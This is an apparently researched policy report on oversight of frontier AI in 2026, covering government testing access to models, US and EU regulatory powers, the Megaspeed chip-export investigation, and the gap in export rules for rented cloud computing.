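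The Office would have two fairly good answers. First, under the Act, a company makes a model available if it supplies the model for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Act does not require a general release, so supplying a few business partners in Europe could be enough. Second, Anthropic did release Fable 5 to the public. If Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions, as Techzine describes it, Anthropic has arguably placed the underlying model on the market. If the Commission's evaluators had the same access as Anthropic's own employees, they might be able to examine that model without the restrictions. Anthropic could reply that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are separate models, and the Act does not clearly settle how different two versions must be to count as separate.

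### Washington asks the companies to wait

The British institute's access was less secure than it had looked in April. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request reportedly also covered Claude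 Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report.

The White House did not need a legal order for this, because the companies had no duty to share anything with the British. The UK government also had no right it could invoke. Its spokesperson stressed that the institute still worked closely with the industry and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

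The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that the institute's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

The institute's position has since become a political question in London. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British policy. These include the lack of statutory powers for model access, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to stop dangerous development.

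### Voluntary access or a legal right

The main argument for voluntary access is speed. The British institute published results on Mythos in the same month Anthropic announced it, while ENISA waited five months. An institute can also see a model before it reaches any market, when a warning is most useful and it is least certain that the AI Act applies. Developers may also share more with testers who cannot fine them. They already give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, which a cautious lawyer might advise against offering to a regulator.

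Regulators also need technical skill, because a right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office with too few people who know how to examine them. The British institute has had three years to build its tests and team.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, argues that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The events of September support his argument. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too strong after the American reversal in October, though he is probably right that the US government will keep treating its lead in AI as a security asset.

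A regulator with a legal right of access does not need the company's goodwill. A provider that refuses the Commission's evaluators risks a fine, and the Commission can order changes if the evaluation reveals a serious risk. A testing institute cannot require the company to act on its findings.

A legal right to access would not have solved every problem. If the Commission's powers had already been in force in June and it had demanded Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to break either EU or American law, because the American order barred it from giving any foreign national access. It would almost certainly have followed the American order, since violating it carried criminal penalties. The Commission would then have had to decide whether to fine a company for obeying its own government.

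The UK could try to combine the two by giving its existing institute a right of access. Developers might then become more guarded, but they would have to weigh this against the value of an independent test that governments trust. The risk looks worth taking because the voluntary arrangement broke down so easily in September.

### The American position in late 2026

The United States has moved towards more supervision without giving CAISI the power to compel anyone. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

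On 3 December the White House announced deadlines under the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. The auditors will also be in a weaker position than a regulator, because the companies that hire them can replace them. Still, they could examine internal practices that no American agency now has a general right to inspect.

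The president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. No statute backs this requirement, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. The administration has other ways to pressure companies, including export controls and government contracts.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a binding alternative. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million, a modest sum for the largest developers, although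 penalties for several violations would add up.

The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill by early October. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the institutes share with each other

Governments could avoid some of these disputes if a body with access shared its findings with those without it. One existing forum for cooperation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (NAAIMES, 2026). The American institute was the first chair. The UK became coordinator when the network took its present name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on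 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members mostly share methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced that they had published a list of practices they agree on for automated tests, along with open questions. In July 2026 they added advice for outside evaluators. Some members, including the AI Office's safety unit, have written about good practice. The Canadian contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. Sharing methods helps a country with a new institute design its tests and makes results from different countries easier to compare, but it does not give anyone access to a model.

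Sharing confidential findings is harder. The founding members made information sharing a priority, but *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that members still had to identify which kinds of information to share. No treaty requires them to share what they learn. Two institutes can work together when the developer agrees, or when they test a model that anyone can download, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

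The AI Office works under stricter rules. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code it obtains in its work. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The British institute and CAISI might not qualify, since neither is a regulator.

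Information could also flow from London or Washington to Brussels, but developers would have most reason to resist this. The Commission might use a British test result as grounds for an investigation and eventually a fine. A developer that feared this could insist on a confidentiality clause or stop giving the institute its models.

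## Megaspeed: the US export agency and the trade in AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, can refuse licences, impose fines and bring prosecutors the evidence for criminal charges, so it does not depend on companies' goodwill as the testing institutes do. But its rules are harder to enforce once the goods it controls leave the country. Its best-known AI case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that reportedly bought high-end Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. In 2024 BIS began to investigate whether Megaspeed had broken export rules, amid suspicions that chips were going on to China. By 8 December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges, and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Congress, meanwhile, was investigating how the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had handled the case.

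### How American law follows a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If a Californian company ships a server full of AI chips to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends the server to Malaysia, that is a re-export, and if a Malaysian data centre then hands it to another firm in the country, that is an in-country transfer. Sending it on to China would be another re-export, and for the most advanced chips it would require a licence. Whoever moves the server must get the licence, even a Malaysian firm that has never dealt with an American official.

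Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, though. Nvidia designs them in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them in Taiwan. American law reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad is subject to American controls if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. Since October 2022, a version of the rule has applied specifically to advanced chips bound for China.

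In 2025 an American company could generally sell such chips to a customer in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, unless the customer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The sale was illegal if the seller knew that the chips would go on to China. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they would, which investigators may infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed this out to the Commerce Department in a March 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction.

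BIS can also act against the buyer by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people who may receive American goods only under licence. This requires much less evidence than a prosecution. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests, or that there is a significant risk that it will. The company gets no hearing beforehand. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a name by majority vote.

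A listing does not take back chips that the company already owns or freeze its bank accounts. It also does not automatically extend to a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that covered firms at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, so for now BIS has to find and name each affiliate itself.

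### Checks on foreign soil

BIS agents can make arrests and carry out search warrants in the United States, but not abroad. There, BIS relies on end-use checks to find out whether a server is at the location given in the paperwork. An official visits the buyer before a licence decision or looks for the goods after delivery. The host government must consent to these checks. In China, commerce ministry officials arrange the visits and come along.

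BIS cannot force a check on a foreign company, but it can restrict exports to the company if a check is refused. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes shipments to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The threat works because the company wants more American goods, so it would do little against a firm that has already received everything it needs.

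A country may also consent to a visit without helping to enforce the controls. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to its Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It expects companies to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that lie to get around them. But because the offence in Singapore is lying, a company that truthfully declared it was sending servers to China might break American law without giving the Singapore police anything to investigate.

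### A small agency and a large trade

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. That budget covers licensing as well as enforcement, for goods ranging from machine tools to chemicals. Nvidia alone had sales of more than $200 billion in its fiscal year to January 2026, although some of those were domestic. One smuggling case in 2026 involved alleged sales of at least $510 million, more than twice the agency's budget for the year.

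BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, for all the goods it controls. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. All seven companies that BIS eventually listed in the Megaspeed case were in that officer's region. A new data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips, and someone has to compare their serial numbers with shipping records to confirm they are the right ones.

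Little is known about how many chips reach China illegally, and estimates vary widely. The same think tank put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the rules. Its reporters had reviewed dozens of sales contracts and company filings and talked to people with direct knowledge of the deals. They could not count deals whose paperwork they never saw, so the true figure could be much higher. But adding up contracts can also count the same chips twice, because traders sometimes sell the same goods more than once. Multiplying the figure by four to estimate a year's smuggling would also be risky, because buyers may have been in an unusual hurry just after the rules changed.

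Banks and Warren also cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's imports of these processors in a single year. This is weaker evidence, because Malaysia was building data centres very fast and purchases by lawful customers would also have raised imports sharply.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Singapore authorities had already charged three men with fraud over servers when he said this. Huang pointed out that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and do not fit in a backpack, but weight matters much less to someone who ships freight under false papers than to a traveller with a suitcase.

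### What the documents show about Megaspeed

Most of what is known comes from two official statements, one from each government, issued five days apart in November 2026. Parts of them are hard to reconcile.

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated 17 November on the department's website, gives the American account. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip diversion and opened the investigation in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

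Singapore's statement, dated 12 November, describes a separate inquiry. Its police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, without a request from any foreign government, because they suspected false declarations about server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. The police could not determine this from declarations made in Singapore, so they needed records from the country the servers came from and the places they ended up.

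The two governments describe the June 2025 visit differently. The American departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS carried out with Singapore's law enforcement officers. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says this was how it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang the same day, but for their own investigation, and took her passport to stop her leaving the country. If Singapore's account is right, the two governments had been investigating the same company for about four months without coordinating.

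The American and Singaporean authorities did not coordinate much better afterwards. Singapore's police wanted information about Super Micro Computer, an American company that supplied servers, and found it only partly cooperative. On 7 July 2025 the police and public prosecutors asked the American authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Singapore says it has received little in response.

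Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, asked the FBI and the Justice Department about this complaint. The FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of charges against three people linked to Super Micro and added nothing more. Those charges may partly explain the silence towards Singapore. Prosecutors preparing a secret indictment have good reason to keep evidence from a foreign police force, and US law restricts what they can share from a grand jury. But the indictment had been public for nearly eight months when Singapore complained.

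In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence relating to the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February after eight months, and barred her from coming back to Singapore. The United States could have requested her extradition during those months only if it had been ready to accuse her of a crime, and it has announced no charges against her or the company. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began.

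Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025 and no longer has a position there (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The company has hired outside lawyers to review what happened.

### Seventeen months before the listing

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Sending them any item covered by American export rules now requires a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. It does not claim that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) stresses.

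That was seventeen months after BIS agents had visited the company. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his own department, the State Department, the War Department (the administration's name for Defense) and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the committee's five votes, enough on paper for a listing even though the Trade Representative has no seat. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS writes the rule. "Commerce has the pen," Bessent said. It is not public whether anyone called a vote.

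There can be good reasons to delay a blacklisting, because it warns a suspect that the government is interested, and a company that expects charges may move goods or destroy records. This argument would have been strong in 2024 but was much weaker by the end of June 2025, when BIS had already interviewed the chief executive in person. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that the Commerce Department should have listed Megaspeed as soon as the investigation began. He also considered it unusual for the department to disregard other agencies' advice on such a matter (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*).

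Nvidia had already decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, so the listing cannot have cut off many direct sales. But it bound every other supplier, including server makers and distributors outside the United States that might not know about Nvidia's internal list, and it named the affiliates. Without figures for what Megaspeed and the six other firms bought between June 2025 and November 2026, it is impossible to tell whether the delay let many chips through.

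The timing of the listing has attracted more attention than its effect. In early November the press reported on a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Commerce posted the listing hours later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why the department had acted only after a public scandal. When asked about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, President Trump said, "He might have delayed it." The remark is odd because Trump still supports Lutnick, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick delayed the listing.

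### Did Commerce hold cases back?

The more serious allegations come largely from unnamed sources. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) marks which parts of the story rest on such sources. Many of these claims come from a New York Times report of November 2026. An unnamed Commerce official told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed BIS investigators in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet the lawyer and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book".

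Part of this account no longer depends on anonymous sources. The lawyer, Tim Teter, confirmed to two House committees in early December that he had contacted BIS, and the committees released the transcript on 7 December. He said he had heard that the Singapore authorities had questioned Alice Huang, and he wanted to know what was going on and whether Nvidia could provide information. He said he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand.

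A company that has sold goods to a suspect has legitimate reasons to talk to investigators, and BIS had asked Nvidia for records three months earlier. The important question is whether the contact changed anything. Two Democratic members of Congress, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia received confidential information about evidence, targets or possible penalties, and whether he himself discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia. The emails known so far fit Commerce's version, because Kessler's recorded answer was proper, but they do not show what he or anyone else said by phone.

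The transfer to the Justice Department can also be read in two ways. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the New York Times report, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request because Justice was running a criminal inquiry. 黃 summarises the same report as saying that Teter's approach led to the halt and the transfer. The first would be ordinary practice, since two agencies interviewing the same witnesses can damage a criminal case, but the second would be a scandal. The departments said in their joint statement that the transfer came after the visit to Singapore, but gave no reason for it.

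The broadest claim appeared on 3 December, when current or former insiders told CBS News that interference from Lutnick and others had nearly halted dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips in 2025. Frustrated investigators started passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). In November, former officials had described "chaos" and micromanagement under Lutnick in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

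Commerce's spokesperson says the department has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and has followed proper procedure. In the joint statement, the two departments count seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the current administration. They also say monetary penalties for export violations have grown eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem. One or two large settlements unrelated to AI chips can cause a jump in penalties. The seventeen defendants show that the government as a whole has brought cases, but not that Commerce pursued them vigorously, because the total would include any case that frustrated investigators had taken to the FBI. The anonymous accounts also have weaknesses. Former employees may have grievances, and an official whose case did not go forward may not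 know that another agency had asked for a pause. Internal Commerce documents could settle much of this. How many cases BIS opened in 2025 and what became of each one should be fairly easy to establish, unlike who influenced whom.

Congress has started to press the Commerce Department about Nvidia and Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to a public hearing on 10 December. When he prepared to withdraw, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called it "troubling and potentially telling" and ordered the department to preserve its records on the two companies (Faisal, 2026, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*). Scott also threatened to compel him to appear (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The two sides first agreed on a sworn interview, then on public testimony on 17 December.

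The pressure comes from both parties, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Some lawmakers want to strip Lutnick of his authority over export controls. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who expects to lead the subcommittee that oversees the department's funding, says he is prepared to withhold it. That would put pressure on Lutnick, but it could also worsen the shortage of inspectors unless Van Hollen exempted BIS.

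### Two cases that reached court

Other chip cases have got further. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The servers contained Nvidia's H200 chips, which need a licence for export to China, and the more advanced B200, which nobody could legally export there. Banks and Warren put the value at about $510 million, while Garekar puts it at $2.5 billion. The figures may measure different things. For example, the lower one may cover only what prosecutors can trace to China, and the higher one everything the front company bought.

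The FBI's investigation of a smaller business, a technology company near Los Angeles, also led to an arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the company's owner of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China by falsifying paperwork and shipping through third countries. An FBI official said that the Chinese government was the buyer, and in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) he thanked other agencies and the private sector for their help. No verdict had been reported in either case by early December, and Super Micro itself faces no charges.

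| | Megaspeed | Super Micro case | Los Angeles case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged value | No official figure | $510 million or $2.5 billion, depending on the account | More than $300 million |
| Main suspects | A foreign company; six people under investigation outside Singapore | Three people linked to an American company | The owner of an American company |
| Suspected route | Through Singapore and Malaysia | Through a front company in Southeast Asia | Through third countries |
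| Leading agency | BIS, then the Justice Department | Justice Department | FBI, with help from BIS and others |
| Result by 8 December 2026 | Entity List; no charges | Three people charged in March | One person charged and arrested in October |

The main difference is where the people and the records were. Both American cases also involved shipments through other countries, so foreign routes alone do not stop prosecutors. But in each case somebody in the United States had allegedly organised or approved the sales. An American court can order an American supplier to hand over its emails and invoices, and agents can arrest a defendant who is in the country. If the paperwork was false, prosecutors can build much of the case by comparing what the defendants declared with what they wrote to each other, and may not need to find the servers.

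In the Megaspeed case, the United States had Nvidia's sales records, while Singapore had the declarations and, for a while, the former chief executive. Any evidence of where the servers went after Malaysia was in a third or fourth country. Each government could investigate the part of the transaction on its own territory, but found that this was not enough. The American authorities seem to have been better placed to help Singapore than Singapore was to help them, because Super Micro is based in California.

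The Los Angeles case is consistent with the claim that BIS investigators turned to the FBI, but adds little support for it. An FBI-led investigation with BIS in a supporting role is what one would expect if the claim were true, but it is also normal when the alleged buyer is a foreign government, because the FBI is responsible for counterintelligence.

Nvidia has so far been a witness in such prosecutions. It has received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases that do not focus on it, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Its records may be the best evidence of where the chips went first, though a manufacturer often loses track of them once a distributor has resold the servers.

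### More inspections and closer cooperation

Banks and Warren want BIS to stop relying on assurances from sellers. In March they asked the department to pause licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until BIS had verified the customers in person. Under their proposal, future buyers would have to accept independent audits and would automatically lose their licence after a proven breach.

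Audits would help, because BIS could make the buyer pay for them and would not need an officer in every country. The proposal to pause all licences is harder to defend. It would stop lawful data centres along with suspicious ones, and a handful of officials could take years to visit them all. It would also miss sales that do not need a licence. The governments of Malaysia or Thailand might be less willing to admit inspectors if their own projects were waiting for chips.

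Singapore may be the easier place to begin. On 24 November its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his government was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). He described the project modestly, and it need not mean that Singapore will adopt the American rules as its own. Even a fixed channel for each police force to request shipping records from the other, with a deadline for replies, would have saved months in this case. The United States would have to answer Singapore's requests as well as send its own.

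BIS could also make better use of information from companies. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, says the department is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep the burden of compliance manageable. An exporter that cannot get a clear answer about a customer may refuse a lawful order or accept a bad one. It is also less likely to volunteer a suspicion if BIS contacts it only when it is in trouble.

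### Chips that report where they are

A chip could also help to check its own location. In May 2025, Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a location check for advanced chips before export and make sellers tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional location software for customers who want to monitor their own equipment.

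The most practical way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and no software can make the signal go faster.

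The check can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often congested and cables rarely run straight. A chip in Malaysia could appear much farther away than it is. BIS or the manufacturer would need reliable servers close to the chips' expected locations. A radius of 1,000 kilometres can also include more than one country. The result is reliable only if the secret key and the software that protects it are secure, and a well-funded owner with physical possession of the chip could try to attack them.

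Nvidia objects to making such features compulsory, and has argued that remote controls built into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a good argument against a "kill switch" that could turn a chip off remotely, but a weaker one against a feature that only answers a message. Even so, any added software can contain flaws. Compulsory features could also hurt sales, because customers who do not trust the American government may prefer a Chinese chip to one that reports its location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market.

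Location checks could still help BIS, which has so few inspectors, decide which data centres to visit first. They would not cover older chips unless the manufacturer could add the feature through an update. They also would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet, which is a separate gap in the rules.

### Rewards for people who report smuggling

Smuggling on this scale needs accountants, freight agents and engineers, and some of them know what is going on. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, has long paid rewards in the same range. On a $100 million fine, an informant could receive $10 million to $30 million, enough to make up for losing a career.

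Informants are useful to BIS because they can be in countries where its agents have no powers. A warehouse manager in Malaysia could send it photographs without anyone needing the Malaysian government's permission. But the manager might be fired, sued or worse, and US protections against retaliation would not help much in Malaysia.

Rewards also depend on collecting the fines. A large American manufacturer can pay, but a front company abroad may have no money left by the time BIS finds it, and the informant would then get nothing. The bill would therefore work best against firms BIS can already reach. Generous rewards would also attract false and useless tips, which BIS staff would have to read. Even a good tip would not have been enough if, as the insiders claim, the department already had cases it was not pursuing.

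Like the Schatz and Warner bill, Cotton's bill and the whistleblower bill will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January. The new majority's interest in Megaspeed may make it easier to revive them, but Congress would also have to give BIS enough staff to act on data from the chips and reports from informants.

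## Rented computing power: a gap in US export law and the rule that narrowed it

Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent Nvidia's best chips from a data centre in Malaysia, or almost anywhere else outside China, although shipping the same chips to Beijing required a licence. The company's engineers could log in from Beijing, train a model and download the result while the chips stayed outside China.

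### What counts as an export

In October 2008, a company asked BIS whether the export rules covered the sale of computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in January that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" and therefore is not exporting anything.

The provider therefore did not need to ask about its customers' nationality, and it did not count as the exporter if a foreign customer took the results of a computation abroad. BIS still required Americans to get a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

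BIS kept this view in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covers online shops whose customers use software on a server instead of downloading it. A foreign customer sends data to the American server and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country.

Both opinions were letters about particular facts, and BIS could have changed its position. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and logging in to a remote computer does not fit easily into any of these. So when the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, renting computing power was a simple way around the restrictions.

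The 2009 letter also offered the start of a solution, because it showed that BIS could attach conditions to hardware even if it could not regulate the cloud service running on it. At the time, companies could export some computers without an individual licence if they kept nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS wrote that this condition still applied if the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service. It waived the condition only where a customer might be using several machines at once and nobody could tell which ones.

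### Early attempts to close the gap

BIS first addressed ownership of the chips. Since November 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. This made it harder for a Chinese company to equip its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could still rent computing power in someone else's.

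In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. The proposal would have done little about a Malaysian company renting out its own servers.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further. For certain exports, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside 18 approved destinations, according to a summary on JD Supra. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month BIS warned that chips for a cloud company might need a licence if the seller knew they would be used to train models for Chinese firms, but the warning covered only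 models that would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

By early 2026 the government was also attaching conditions to individual chip sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes one that required buyers to screen their customers, so that companies on American blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries could not use the chips remotely. This helped only where a sale needed a licence.

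Congress could settle the question of BIS's mandate. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Republican congressman Mike Lawler, would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS control remote access to sensitive items as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it too. If it became law, BIS would still have to write rules under it, but a cloud company would find those rules harder to challenge in court.

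### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

Dropping the Diffusion Rule made it unclear whether the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied. The rule had moved that requirement into a new worldwide one, and BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule's new parts. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes confusion in the industry about this.

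BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said the licence requirement had applied all along, including to subsidiaries outside China whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. It let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". It also reminded companies of the procedure for reporting their own violations. In *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says it thinks the reminder may mean BIS expects exporters to review their past sales.

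The guidance covered who could receive chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive them, but a Malaysian-owned data centre nearby usually did not, and it could then rent the chips to the subsidiary.

### How the November rule works

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because it was an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, while BIS was still collecting comments. This was during the Megaspeed affair, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

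BIS now has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write. Its press release attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

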